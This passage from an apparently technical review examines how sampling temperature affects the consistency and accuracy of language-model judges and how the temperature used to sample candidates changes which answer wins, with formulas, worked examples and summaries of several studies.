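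Wu and colleagues also compared GPT-4 Vision's preferences with human ones at several temperatures. As the temperature rose, the judge agreed with people less often and gave the same verdict on identical requests less often. The researchers therefore recommend low temperatures for labelling. They show both trends in a graph but give no exact figures in the text, so the result is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

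Accuracy and consistency needn't fall at the same rate. Let $r$ be the share of pairs on which the judge's most likely verdict matches the human one, and let $f$ be the chance that a single run departs from that verdict. With two possible verdicts and the same $f$ for every pair,

$$\text{accuracy} = r - f(2r - 1), \qquad \text{repeat agreement} = 1 - 2f(1 - f)$$

GPT-4 Vision matched people on roughly 70% of pairs in two datasets. If the judge's favourite verdict matches people on 70% of pairs ($r$ = 0.7), and the share of runs that depart from that favourite ($f$) rises from 0 to 0.1, accuracy falls by 4 percentage points and repeat agreement by 18. Accuracy falls less because departures correct some wrong verdicts as well as spoiling right ones. The loss is probably even smaller in practice, because most departures happen on close calls, where the favourite is less reliable.

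Under the same formula, if the favourite is wrong on more than half the pairs in a group, randomness raises accuracy on that group without making the judge any better at telling the answers apart. Results that improve at higher temperatures therefore need careful interpretation.

Wu and colleagues also had GPT-4V judge 1,000 samples from one set of human preferences and 500 from another, either by scoring each image or by ranking the images directly. It matched people more often when it scored. In the 2024 benchmark of answers about images, people agreed with GPT-4V's verdicts on pairs of answers more often than with its scores. The two findings are compatible because Wu and colleagues used the scores only to decide which image was better, while the benchmark's annotators assessed the actual scores.

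In a second early test, Muldrew and colleagues had GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-turbo label the same 50 pairs of texts twice at a range of temperatures, before choosing one as the oracle for their training experiments. GPT-4 repeated its choice more than 90% of the time and GPT-3.5-turbo about 60%. Random choices between two options would agree 50% of the time. With 50 pairs, the margin of error around 60% is about 14 points either way, so the test can't distinguish GPT-3.5-turbo's choices from random ones. Muldrew and colleagues chose GPT-4 despite its higher cost.

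### Six temperatures, ten repeats

Li, Sleem and colleagues ran the most detailed temperature test, on text. They tested judges at temperatures of 0.01, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 and 3, ten times each, on 500 questions with two answers apiece. Of these, 350 came from MT-Bench and had human verdicts. The other 150 came from MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions without human verdicts on competing answers. For those, GPT-5.4 saw the correct option and labelled the better answer, so "agreement" on MMLU-Pro means agreement with another model.

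The judges worked in three formats: comparing two answers, comparing two answers with a reference answer at hand, and scoring each answer separately from 1 to 10. Each format had two prompts, one for a verdict alone and one for a brief reason followed by a verdict. The table gives the results for pair comparisons without a reference answer on MT-Bench, at temperatures of 0.01, 1 and 3, in that order.

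| Judge and prompt | Repeat agreement | Agreement with people | Unreadable verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next 80B, verdict only | 0.98, 0.96, 0.84 | 0.61, 0.62, 0.59 | 0%, 0%, 7% |
| Qwen3-Next 80B, reason first | 0.94, 0.90, 0.66 | 0.59, 0.59, 0.53 | 4%, 6%, 37% |
| Gemma 3 27B, verdict only | 1.00, 0.99, 0.93 | 0.59, 0.59, 0.58 | 0%, 0%, 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B, reason first | 0.99, 0.96, 0.86 | 0.56, 0.56, 0.55 | 0%, 0%, 7% |

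Repeat agreement fell much faster than agreement with people, as the formulas above predict. Across the 24 combinations of judge, format, prompt and question set in the full results, repeat agreement fell by an average of 7 percentage points between temperatures of 0.01 and 1, while agreement with the reference labels fell by about 1 point. Other text-only studies fit this pattern. In their grading-scale study, Li and colleagues found that agreement with people hardly changed between 0.1 and 1, and the judges that Feng and colleagues tested had almost the same rate of instability at every temperature.

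The damage at temperature 3 is worse than the middle column suggests once unreadable verdicts are counted. Li, Sleem and colleagues give a formula that counts an unreadable verdict as a miss, but their numbers make sense only if they left such verdicts out. If they had counted them, the 63% of Qwen's reasoned verdicts that were readable at temperature 3 would have matched people 84% of the time, compared with about 60% at lower temperatures. If every unreadable verdict counts as a miss, Qwen's agreement falls from about 0.57 at temperature 0.01 to 0.33 at temperature 3.

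Some format failures persist at low temperature. On MMLU-Pro, 25% of Qwen's reasoned pair verdicts were unreadable at temperature 0.01, and 28% at temperature 1. Gemma produced almost no unreadable verdicts at either setting. Lowering the temperature would therefore have prevented few of Qwen's failures on those questions, and a different output format might have prevented more.

The judge's verdicts are less consistent at every temperature in the table when the prompt requires a reason. This fits the idea that writing an analysis gives randomness more chances to change the verdict, but the prompts also differ in other ways. In plain pair comparisons, the prompt that requires a reason also lists criteria to weigh (helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth and creativity), while the other prompt lists none, so some of the difference may come from the criteria.

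Li, Sleem and colleagues compared all runs at temperatures of 1.5 and above with all runs below 1.5. The higher temperatures lowered repeat agreement by 0.103 for plain pair comparisons, 0.138 for comparisons with a reference answer and 0.161 for separate scores. Whether the judge gave a reason made less difference than the format, with a drop of 0.141 with a reason and 0.127 without. Agreement probably fell most for separate scores because a one-point change in either score can turn a tie into a win, or the reverse.

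These averages are of limited use for choosing a temperature. The comparison puts 0.01 and 1 in the same group, but most users are choosing between those two, and few run a judge at 2 or 3. The paper presents the averages as the output of a causal inference method. Such methods usually correct for differences between groups, but every question was run at every temperature, so a plain difference between averages would have measured the same effect.

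Llama 3.1 8B, one of the paper's smaller judges, unexpectedly became more consistent as the temperature rose, even though it also produced more unreadable verdicts. Li, Sleem and colleagues suggest that it was close to guessing at random, but random guesses would make verdicts less consistent. If their program counts two consecutive unreadable outputs as the same verdict, the increase in unreadable outputs could explain the higher consistency.

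### Does a hot judge think harder?

Li, Sleem and colleagues conclude from their own examples that judges analyse answers more thoroughly at high temperatures, and that high temperatures become essential when a judgment needs deeper reasoning. They propose having one model judge at a high temperature and a second model correct its output at a low one.

The agreement figures don't support this. In 23 of the 24 combinations, the judge agreed with the reference labels less often at temperature 3 than at 0.01, and in the other it agreed equally often.

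The main example is a question about the chance that two dice total at least 3. The right answer is 35/36, because only a pair of ones falls short. According to the judge's analysis at temperature 0.01, the first answer gave 1/3 and the second gave 1. The judge called both wrong and preferred the second for its better method. At temperature 2, it reached the same verdict in a longer analysis.

At temperature 3, the judge credited the second answer with the correct result, which contradicts both earlier analyses. It again wrote that the second answer was preferable, although Li, Sleem and colleagues describe the final verdict as a tie. The analysis is longer, but the added text includes what appears to be a mistake. The bicycle example suggests that a judge could still gain from considering several analyses, but that gain would come from combining many runs, for instance by majority vote,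 rather than from a single run at a high temperature.

### How far scores move

A judge's scores can change without changing the order of the responses. In a small text-only test in *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026), a judge scored 30 responses five times at each of three temperatures. The typical standard deviation of the five scores was 0.07 at temperature 0, 0.59 at 0.5 and 1.01 at 1. But the rank correlation between the responses' average scores and their true levels was about 0.88 at all three temperatures.

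That stability is partly due to the design. The responses came from only three levels, −3, 0 and +3, so most comparisons were between responses that differed widely. The correlation also uses the average of five scores, while many users collect only one.

Answers closer in quality are much harder to rank from single scores. In his test at temperature 1, Yagubyan also had the two judges score each answer 50 times from 1 to 10. Repeated scores for the same answer had a standard deviation of about 0.6, but the average gap between the two answers to a question was only 0.19 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.36 for GPT-4.1-mini. If the scores were normally distributed, an answer whose average score was 0.36 higher would come out ahead in only about two runs out of three.

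In *Same Input, Different Scores*, Lau (2026) compared five commercial judges on answers from a company's chatbot. Each judge scored relevance, accuracy and completeness from 0 to 1, ten times at temperature 0 and ten times at temperature 1. Lowering the temperature removed nearly all the variation in Gemini 2.5 Flash's scores and some of the variation in GPT-4o's and GPT-4o-mini's. It made little difference to Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Haiku's completeness scores varied more at temperature 0 than at temperature 1.

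Average scores barely changed between the two temperatures, but at temperature 1, Gemini gave some answers an accuracy score of 0 in some runs and 1 in others. A company that used a single score to decide whether to send one of these answers to a customer could make opposite decisions from one run to the next. Completeness was the least stable of the three criteria, perhaps because the judge must decide how much an answer should include.

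### Why temperature 0 doesn't guarantee identical verdicts

At temperature 0 the software no longer draws tokens at random, but identical requests often still produce different text because the logits can differ slightly between runs.

Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of additions can change the total. With four digits, 1000 + 0.4 rounds to 1000, and adding another 0.4 still gives 1000. But adding the two 0.4s first gives 0.8, and 1000 + 0.8 rounds to 1001. A server handles many users' requests in batches, and the batch size can change the order in which the server adds numbers to compute each logit. Yagubyan also mentions quantization, which stores a model's numbers with fewer digits to save memory. If a provider runs differently quantized copies of a model, the same request can produce slightly different logits depending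 on which copy receives it.

These differences are tiny, and they can change which token is chosen only when the two highest logits are almost equal. This can happen at only one token if the judge gives its verdict immediately, but at any token if it writes an analysis first, and one changed word can alter the rest of the text. If each token had a 1 in 5,000 chance of changing, two 300-token analyses would diverge about 6% of the time. Many of those divergences would leave the verdict unchanged, but some would change it.

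A temperature close to 0 also leaves a little ordinary sampling randomness. At 0.01, the judge still picks the less likely of two verdicts 12% of the time when their logits differ by 0.02, but almost never when they differ by 0.1.

Yagubyan ran his main test at temperature 1, then ran each comparison ten more times at temperature 0. The flip rate fell from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. A small part of the fall may come from using fewer runs, which lowers the measured rate. At temperature 0, GPT-4.1-mini still changed its verdict on 7 of the 29 questions, and on one its flip rate was 50%.

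Yagubyan attributes these remaining flips to the servers, but the random order of the answers could also explain some of them. A judge that always picked the first answer shown would be completely predictable, but its verdicts in this test would still split about evenly between the two answers. GPT-4.1-mini's 50% flip rate on one question matches that pattern.

Studies that kept the order fixed found smaller effects for some models. Norman and colleagues saw almost no variation in Qwen 3 8B's verdicts on MT-Bench. Paruchuri and colleagues repeated questions about images and found that Gemini Pro 3.1 varied less than Gemini Flash 3. Verdicts therefore do vary between identical requests at temperature 0, but how much they vary depends heavily on the model and its provider.

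Yagubyan also reports that GPT-4o-mini preferred the first answer on 72% of questions, but the random order makes this figure harder to interpret. If his counts followed the position of the answers, a judge that always preferred the same text would appear to flip half the time. GPT-4o-mini, however, had a flip rate of 0 on eight questions, so the counts more likely follow the texts. In that case, the 72% may reflect a preference for one model's writing. The answers labelled A came from GPT-4o-mini itself, and Yagubyan acknowledges that a preference for its own family's answers could explain part of the result.

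### Requests for temperature 0 that have no effect

Some models accept a temperature setting but ignore it. Parikh (2026) found this in *The One-Word Census*, a study of how similar language models' answers are. He asked 105 models for one-word answers to 96 simple requests, such as naming a tree. He did this first at temperature 1 and then at temperature 0, and checked whether each model's answers became less varied.

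Requests went through OpenRouter, a service that passes them on to the companies hosting the models. Of the 105 routes, 58 applied the requested temperature of 0. The other 47 did not, including those for every Claude model in the study and every GPT model from GPT-5 on. If a paper reports running one of these judges "at temperature 0", the setting may therefore have had no effect.

Parikh's test may overcount the routes that ignore the temperature setting. He counted a route as applying the setting if the ratio of different answers to runs fell by at least 0.05 over four runs. That ratio can't fall much for a model that already gives the same answer almost every time. Claude Opus 4.5 averaged only about 1.2 different answers per request over eight runs at temperature 1. Perfect repetition at temperature 0 could lower its ratio by at most about 0.05 over four runs, so the test could easily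 miss a setting that worked. This objection is weaker for models such as GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, whose answers varied more.

An ignored temperature setting would also explain Lau's results for the two Claude judges. If both temperatures produced the same randomness, the scores would vary by similar amounts, and either set could vary more by chance. Lau found roughly this pattern, including the greater variation in Haiku's completeness scores at temperature 0.

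But in JudgeSense, Claude Haiku 4.5's ratings were almost perfectly repeatable over a direct connection at temperature 0, which suggests that the model was running with little or no randomness. Whether the temperature setting works may depend on the connection and the date as well as the model.

The surest way to check whether the temperature setting has an effect is to test the judge through the same connection that will be used for the real requests. The judge should evaluate the same items several times at temperature 0 and several times at 1, with the images, instructions and order of candidates fixed. The items should be close calls on which its verdicts vary at temperature 1, because otherwise a lower temperature can't make them more consistent. If the verdicts vary just as much at 0, the setting is probably having no effect.

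## How the temperature used to sample the candidates changes which one wins

The temperature used to sample the candidates changes which answers the judge has to rank, while the judge's instructions and its own temperature change how it ranks them. Sampling the candidates at a different temperature can therefore change which one wins and how accurate the judge appears, even if the judge stays the same.

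### From near-duplicates to mistakes

Suppose a vision-language model describes a photograph of a green bicycle eight times. At a low temperature, the descriptions will be nearly identical, perhaps "A green bicycle leans against a wall" and "A green bicycle is leaning against the wall". A judge that has to pick a winner must choose based on trivial differences in wording. At a higher temperature, some descriptions will mention the saddle and the basket, and some will contain mistakes.

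Under the softmax formula, mistakes become more likely as the temperature rises. Suppose that when the model reaches the colour, "green" has a logit of 2 and "red" has a logit of 0. At a temperature of 0.5, each description has a 2% chance of calling the bicycle red, and the chance that at least one of the eight does so is 14%. These chances rise to 12% and 64% at a temperature of 1, and to 21% and 85% at 1.5.

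A judge that checks the colour against the photograph can discard descriptions that get it wrong, but one that favours detail over truth may choose a description of a red bicycle with a wicker basket. More varied candidates are more likely to include such a description.

Even a fairly high temperature doesn't always prevent duplicates. In the text-only study *Macro* (2026), models edited a text ten times at a temperature of 1.1, trying to change another prediction about it. On the inputs where none of the ten edits worked, Qwen3-4B produced only 4.5 distinct candidates on average, while Gemma3-12B produced 9.6. As the temperature rose from 0.7 to 1.1 to 1.5, the candidates became steadily more distinct, but the share that worked changed by at most a few percentage points, in no consistent direction.

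*From Tokens to Semantics* (2026), another text-only study, groups a model's answers to each question by meaning, so answers that are worded differently can still count as the same. Raising the temperature from 0.3 to 1.2 generally reduced the share of questions on which all the answers meant the same thing. But the extra variety didn't make hallucinations consistently easier to detect, because some of it was unrelated to whether an answer was right.

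Higher temperatures also tend to reduce quality, especially on hard tasks. Many systems try to limit this by removing the least likely tokens before sampling. According to *Control the Temperature* (2025), several common ways of doing this usually follow the same trade-off between diversity and quality, and none is clearly best.

### The best of eight

A higher temperature can lower the average quality of the candidates and still improve the winner. As an invented example, suppose the quality of one model's answers to a question follows a normal distribution (a bell curve). At a low temperature, the mean $\mu$ is 7.0 and the standard deviation $\sigma$ is 0.3. At a high temperature, the mean is 6.6 and the standard deviation is 0.9.

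Each candidate's quality is then $q = \mu + \sigma z$, where $z$ comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The candidate with the largest $z$ also has the highest quality, so the best of $N$ independent candidates has an average quality of

$$\mu + e_N\,\sigma, \qquad e_N = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} z\,N\,\varphi(z)\,\Phi(z)^{N-1}\,dz$$

Here $\varphi$ is the density of that standard distribution and $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a draw is below $z$. The number $e_N$ is the average of the largest of $N$ draws. It is 0 for one draw, 0.56 for two, 0.85 for three and 1.42 for eight. The best of eight therefore averages 7.0 + 1.42 × 0.3 = 7.4 at the low temperature and 6.6 + 1.42 × 0.9 = 7.9 at the high one.

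That calculation assumes a judge that always finds the best candidate. Suppose instead that the judge's score for each candidate is its true quality plus an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation $\tau$ of 0.9. The scores then have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \tau^2}$, and only a fraction $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2 + \tau^2)$ of a candidate's lead in score reflects a lead in quality. The candidate with the highest score has an average quality of

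$$\mu + e_N\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \tau^2}}$$

| Candidates | Perfect judge, low temperature | Perfect judge, high temperature | Noisy judge, low temperature | Noisy judge, high temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.00 | 6.60 | 7.00 | 6.60 |
| 2 | 7.17 | 7.11 | 7.05 | 6.96 |
| 3 | 7.25 | 7.36 | 7.08 | 7.14 |
| 8 | 7.43 | 7.88 | 7.14 | 7.51 |
| 32 | 7.62 | 8.46 | 7.20 | 7.92 |

With either judge, the low temperature is better for one or two candidates and the high temperature is better for three or more. With eight candidates, the high temperature would lose its advantage if the judge were much worse, with an error whose standard deviation was about 2.4 or more.

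### Why the same judge looks more consistent

We can use the same assumptions to predict how often the judge puts two random candidates in the right order. Let $x$ be the difference in the candidates' quality divided by its standard deviation, and let $y$ be the difference in the judge's errors on them divided by its standard deviation. Then $x$ and $y$ are independent standard normal variables, so the point $(x, y)$ is equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin.

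If the first candidate is better, $x$ is positive. The judge gets the order wrong when $\sigma x + \tau y$ is negative, which happens in a wedge of $90° - \arctan(\sigma/\tau)$ out of the 180° with positive $x$. Therefore

$$P(\text{right order}) = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arctan(\sigma/\tau)}{180°}$$

At the low temperature, $\sigma/\tau$ is 1/3 and the angle is 18.4°, so the judge is right 60% of the time. At the high temperature, the ratio is 1 and the angle is 45°, so the judge is right 75% of the time.

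Its repeat agreement rises too. If the judge's errors are fresh on every run, the score differences from two runs have a correlation of $\rho = \sigma^2/(\sigma^2 + \tau^2)$, and

$$\text{repeat agreement} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin \rho}{180°}$$

This gives 53% at the low temperature and 67% at the high one. The judge is the same, but it looks more accurate and more consistent at the high temperature because the candidates differ more. Two teams that sampled their candidates differently could easily conclude that one had the better judge. The difference also fits Feng and colleagues' finding that judges contradicted themselves much more often when one model wrote all the answers than when six very different models did.

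If the judge made the same errors on every run, it would still be right only 60% or 75% of the time, but its repeat agreement would be 100% at both temperatures.

### Where the example breaks down

The advantage of the high temperature depends heavily on assuming a bell curve, which puts as many candidates far above the mean as far below it. At high temperatures the extra spread may come mostly from failures. Suppose 83.5% of candidates have a quality of 7.0 and the other 16.5% have a quality of about 4.6. The mean and standard deviation are still 6.6 and 0.9, but no candidate is better than 7.0, so the best of eight is worse than the 7.4 available at the low temperature.

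The judge would still order pairs of one failed and one sound candidate correctly more often than it orders pairs sampled at the low temperature. High accuracy on candidates that vary widely in quality therefore doesn't show that a higher temperature produced a better winner.

Tasks that an answer simply passes or fails follow another rule. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability $p$, at least one of $N$ independent attempts succeeds with probability

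$$1 - (1-p)^N$$

This rises with $p$ for every $N$. As *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) points out, the best temperature for one attempt at a given problem is therefore also the best for many attempts. In the invented example, the best temperature for a single question can change with $N$ only because the example scores how good an answer is, not just whether it passes.

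Over a set of problems, the best temperature can still rise with the number of attempts. Suppose an easy problem has a success rate of 90% at a low temperature and 80% at a high one, while a hard problem has rates of 1% and 5%. With one attempt per problem, the model solves 45.5% of the problems on average at the low temperature and 42.5% at the high one. With eight attempts, at least one answer to the easy problem is almost always correct at either temperature, so the hard problem accounts for nearly all the difference. The model then solves 54% on average at the low temperature and 67% at the high one.

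*When Does the Best Sampling Temperature Rise with the Budget?* (2026) gives a general condition for this pattern. Increasing the number of attempts shifts the balance toward higher temperatures if raising the temperature helps tasks with low success rates proportionally at least as much as tasks with high ones. The calculation counts a problem as solved if any attempt is right, but a judge must also find that attempt, which is harder when seven of the eight candidates are wrong.

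Experiments on text models show that raising the temperature helps only up to a point. *LLMs Can Generate a Better Answer by Aggregating Their Own Responses* (2025) sampled several answers to mathematics and science questions from Llama 3 8B and compared ways of getting a final answer from them, including having the model choose one. At a low temperature, the answers were so alike that the method made little difference. Every method improved as the temperature rose to 1.0, but performance fell beyond that because the sampled answers got worse.

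*Optimizing Temperature for Language Models with Multi-Sample Inference* (2025) also reports that performance peaks at a single temperature for each number of samples. The best temperature range moved up as the number of samples grew, but changed only slowly beyond 32. Models whose training was closer to the task did best at higher temperatures. The correlation between the best temperature and the model's distance from the task was −0.90 on a mathematics benchmark and −0.78 on a programming one. A temperature that suits one candidate generator may therefore be too high for another.

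### Stories sampled at three temperatures

Parupudi, Ponnada and colleagues (2026), in *Before and After Temperature*, had judges rank candidates that differed only in their sampling temperature. Llama 3.1 8B answered 500 creative prompts once at each of three temperatures (0.3, 0.8 and 1.5). The prompts asked for stories, unusual uses for objects and continuations of scenes, all in text. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked the three responses to each prompt, which were shown in shuffled order. Three of the paper's authors also ranked the responses to the first 150 prompts without knowing the temperatures.

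Both judges ranked temperature 1.5 last almost every time, GPT-4o on 499 of the 500 prompts and Gemini on all of them. So did the human raters. The instructions partly determined this result, because the judges were told to rank by creativity but penalise incoherence.

The responses at temperature 1.5 were also much worse than one might expect from a typical "creative" setting. The model picked a token from outside its 200 most likely ones at 88% of positions, so much of the text must have been close to random. At 0.8, it picked one from outside the top 100 at only 0.09% of positions. These results show that judges can recognise broken text, but provide little evidence about moderate temperatures.

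The choice between temperatures 0.3 and 0.8 was close. GPT-4o ranked the 0.8 candidate first on 293 prompts and the 0.3 candidate first on 217. Gemini's counts were 321 and 248. All four counts include ties. The human raters' average ranks for the two temperatures differed by less than 0.05.

Parupudi and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.79 between the two judges. That is only slightly higher than the 0.75 that two judges would average if both ranked temperature 1.5 last and ordered the other two by coin toss. Such judges would have a correlation of 1 when they happened to agree and 0.5 when they didn't. The published tie counts and the correlation together imply that the two judges picked the same winner on only about 56% of the prompts where neither declared a tie.

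The agreement among the human raters, 0.77, is almost as close to that baseline. Parupudi and colleagues treat this agreement as a ceiling and note that the average of the two judges exceeded it, correlating at 0.83 with the human majority. Averaging helps here because of how the correlation treats ties. When the judges disagree about the top two, their average is a tie, which has a correlation of 0.87 with either order.

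### Ratings of a weak generator

Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, measured how closely judges' scores matched people's scores for answers sampled at different temperatures. GPT-2 with 124 million parameters answered 100 text questions, each at a low, medium and high temperature. Nine people scored each of the 300 answers from 0 to 100, and so did two small open judges, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The error in the table is the average distance between the judge's score and the average human score.

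| Candidate temperature | Llama 3 8B, correlation with people | Llama 3 8B, error | Qwen 2.5 7B, correlation with people | Qwen 2.5 7B, error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.165 | 32.0 | 0.314 | 22.1 |
| Medium | 0.372 | 26.8 | 0.436 | 19.1 |
| High | 0.264 | 24.3 | 0.184 | 14.7 |

In the invented example, greater spread raises the correlation between the judge's scores and true quality from 0.32 to 0.71. The rise from low to medium temperature in Tiwari's results fits that prediction, but the fall from medium to high doesn't. Perhaps almost all of GPT-2's answers at the high temperature were bad, leaving little difference in quality to detect, or perhaps the judges assessed them less reliably.

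Chance could also explain much of the pattern. With 100 answers per setting, correlations of this size have a margin of error of nearly 0.2 either way, so Tiwari treats the comparison as descriptive.

The error fell steadily as the temperature rose, even where the correlation also fell. This can happen because scoring every answer too high by the same amount increases the error but doesn't change the correlation. Both judges scored too high overall, Llama by 23 points and Qwen by 9.5. If they overscored by less at the high temperature, the error would fall even if they ranked the answers no better.

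GPT-2 dates from 2019 and is tiny by current standards, so its answers probably degrade differently from those of a modern model. The study supports the claim that measured agreement can depend on how the candidates were sampled more strongly than it supports any particular temperature.

### A study that varied the judges' temperature instead

*Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (Song, Zheng and Xu, 2026) describes a much larger study, but it varied the judges' temperature rather than the candidates'. Three judges evaluated the outputs of 32 models on 100 writing tasks at 11 temperatures from 0 to 1, and Song and colleagues describe temperature 0 as removing randomness from the judges.

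The setting may have had little effect on two of those judges, Claude 4.5 Opus and GPT-5.1, because recent models from both families appeared to ignore it in Parikh's test.

The study is still relevant because the models' outputs varied greatly in quality. With the judges at temperature 0, the average correlation between two judges' scores was 0.81 on the outputs of base models, which are not trained to follow instructions, and 0.76 on those of models trained to reason. Across all 32 models, the judges tended to agree less on the outputs of models with higher average quality (rank correlation −0.51).

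Song and colleagues argue that this happens because judges rely on surface features such as formatting and a confident tone. Those features are enough to identify bad writing, but judges weigh them differently when the writing is good. Song and colleagues give examples in which judges praised polished documents with serious factual flaws.

The spread in candidate quality is a simpler explanation for at least part of the result. A base model may write one coherent answer and one nonsensical one, while a strong model's answers may all be fairly good. Two judges with the same errors would then have a higher correlation on the base model's answers.

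Llama 3.1 8B Base, the weakest model in the study, fits this explanation well. It averaged only 1.22 on a scale that starts at 1, so its scores had little room to vary, and agreement on its outputs was the lowest, at 0.595. Song and colleagues suggest that the judges disagreed about how to penalise its incoherent text. Comparing how much the scores varied within each model would help separate these explanations.

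### Sampling every candidate under the same settings

A candidate sampled from a different model or at a different temperature may differ from the others in style as well as accuracy. The difference in style may affect the judge's ranking, and a model trained on those rankings may learn that style.

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF-V*, reduce this problem by sampling all the candidates from one vision-language model. They keep the image, the prompt and the decoding settings fixed and change only the random seed, the number that starts the random draws. The candidates then have similar wording and structure, so more of the difference between them should be in what they claim about the image.

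Similar candidates are harder to rank, so Yu and colleagues also divide the judge's task. A language model splits each description into separate claims and turns each into a yes-or-no question. An open vision-language model takes the image and each question and outputs probabilities for "yes" and "no". A claim counts as wrong if "no" is more likely, and the description with fewer wrong claims wins.

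People agreed with 96.7% of the pairs produced this way, compared with 66.7% when the judge gave each description one overall score. Descriptions with the same number of wrong claims produce no training pair, so the judge doesn't have to choose between nearly identical descriptions over trivial differences. Yu and colleagues also remove pairs until the preferred and rejected descriptions differ in average length by less than one word.

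Yu and colleagues tested same-settings sampling by replacing the preferred descriptions with ones from human annotators. After training, the share of the model's descriptions that mentioned objects absent from the image rose from 10.1% to 25.7%. The human descriptions were of higher quality, so Yu and colleagues attribute the increase to shallow differences in style. But the replacement changed the source, style and content at once, and the comparison did not test the effect of temperature.

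They want more varied candidates when the goal is to pick one good answer rather than to create training pairs. Their trained 7-billion-parameter model wrote 32 descriptions, and they selected one using the probabilities the model had learned in training. This lowered the share of descriptions that mention absent objects from 10.5% to 6.8%. For their 12-billion-parameter model, choosing from 16 descriptions left this share at 4.5% but reduced hallucinated responses from 35.6% to 29.5% on a benchmark labelled by people.

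Other work on vision-language training also fixes the candidate temperature. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs via Object-aware Preference Optimization* (2025) sampled all its candidates at 0.7. No published study appears to have compared several candidate temperatures in this kind of training while keeping the judge and the images fixed.

The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes the closest test, which used mathematics problems in text. During training, the model samples a group of solutions and learns from the differences in their rewards. If the temperature is too low, the solutions may all be correct, and if it is too high, they may all be wrong. In either case the rewards are the same, so the model learns nothing from the group. A model trained on samples drawn at a temperature of 0.6 learned more slowly than one trained at 1.0. The rewards were based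 on whether the answers were correct, so the result doesn't show how a multimodal judge's errors would change the best temperature.

### Making the candidates differ on purpose

Some researchers deliberately widen the differences in quality between candidates. In *Instruction-Oriented Preference Alignment for Enhancing Multi-Modal Comprehension Capability of MLLMs* (2025), a model answers some requests with the original image and others with a distorted version. The distortion tends to cause visual mistakes in the answers, which makes the differences clearer to the judge. This controls the type of error more directly than raising the temperature, which can also damage grammar or add irrelevant remarks.

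Another option is to take candidates from several models. In *Improving Large Vision and Language Models by Learning from a Panel of Peers*, Hernandez, Shi and colleagues (2025) had three vision-language models write 15 answers each and score one another's answers. They then trained the models on the highest- and lowest-scoring answers, provided the two scores differed by at least 0.75. Scores run from 0.2 to 1, so a pair qualifies only if one answer is rated nearly perfect and the other very poor. Small judging errors would seldom reverse the order of such a pair.

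Taking the best of 15 answers from one model gave worse results than using the panel. Hernandez and colleagues attribute this to the lack of varied perspectives, but the full panel also had three times as many candidates, so the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of different models from the benefit of more candidates. It also doesn't refute the case for sampling with the same settings, since the panel may gain useful knowledge from its members even if their styles add some confusion.

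Mixing temperatures within a single model would be an easier way to add variety. According to *One Temperature to Rule Them All?* (2026), the best possible mixture usually gives only a modestly better chance of getting at least one correct answer than a single temperature chosen to suit the number of samples. If the judge reacts to style, that gain is a weak reason to put candidates from different temperatures in the same batch.

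## When changed verdicts change the ranking

Rewording the instruction, raising the temperature or running the judge again can change some of its verdicts. If the judge is ranking answers to one question, a single changed verdict can change which answer wins. A ranking of models over hundreds of questions can stay the same despite many changed verdicts, because changes that favour one model partly cancel those that favour another.

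### One question or a thousand

Suppose a judge compares the four magazine answers in pairs, and its six verdicts match GPT-4V's order of C, B, A, D. C wins three comparisons and B wins two. If the verdict on C and B flips, B takes first place with three wins. If C instead loses to A or D, it ties for first. Flipping any one of the other three verdicts changes only the lower places. In best-of-N selection, a single flip can therefore change the answer that the user sees.

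In Yagubyan's test of two prompts, the most common verdict on a question sometimes changed with the prompt.

Now suppose a judge compares two models' answers to 1,000 questions and prefers the first model on 600. If 15% of all verdicts flip at random, the first model loses 90 of its wins and gains 60 of its rival's. It still leads, with 57%. If it wins a share $p$ of the questions and every verdict has the same chance $f$ of flipping, its expected share $p'$ satisfies

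$$p' - \tfrac{1}{2} = (1 - 2f)\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

Random flips therefore shrink the expected lead but can't reverse it while $f$ is below one half. The first model's actual share varies around 57%, but with 1,000 questions its standard deviation is only 1.1 percentage points, so the model would almost never fall behind. With 20 questions and an original score of 12 to 8, that model would fall behind in about 11% of runs and tie in another 16%.

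Rewording the judge's instructions can affect the ranking more than random flips do, even when it changes fewer verdicts. If new instructions move 110 of the first model's wins to its rival and none in the other direction, the model drops to 49% and falls behind. Only 11% of the verdicts changed, compared with 15% in the random case, but they all favored the rival, so the model lost 110 wins rather than a net 30. Running the judge again with the new wording would give the same result.

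Random flips cancel only if they affect both models' wins about equally often. If most of the first model's wins are narrow and its rival's are clear, 20% of the first model's wins might flip and none of the rival's. The first model's share of wins would then fall from 60% to 48%, putting it behind its rival under the same instructions.

### Ten reruns of the same leaderboard

In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) tested how far random flips cancel in practice, using text only. Judges at temperature 0 compared ten models' answers with a fixed baseline answer on 500 prompts from the Arena-Hard benchmark and 805 from the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark. Each judge repeated every comparison ten times.

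Two runs of Gemini 2.5 Pro disagreed on about 5% of verdicts. On Arena-Hard, all ten runs gave the same verdict on 87.5% of comparisons, and two runs disagreed about 40% of the time on the rest. The same models still filled the top three and the top five places in every run. No model went from beating the baseline to losing to it, but this was probably an easy test. The baseline answers came from 2023 versions of GPT-4, so many of the newer models were probably far from a 50% win rate.

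The order did change between models that were almost tied. On AlpacaEval 2, Llama 4 Maverick had a win rate of 39.6% and Llama 3.3 70B had 39.3%, a difference of about two wins in 805 comparisons. Llama 3.3 70B finished ahead in four of Gemini's ten runs.

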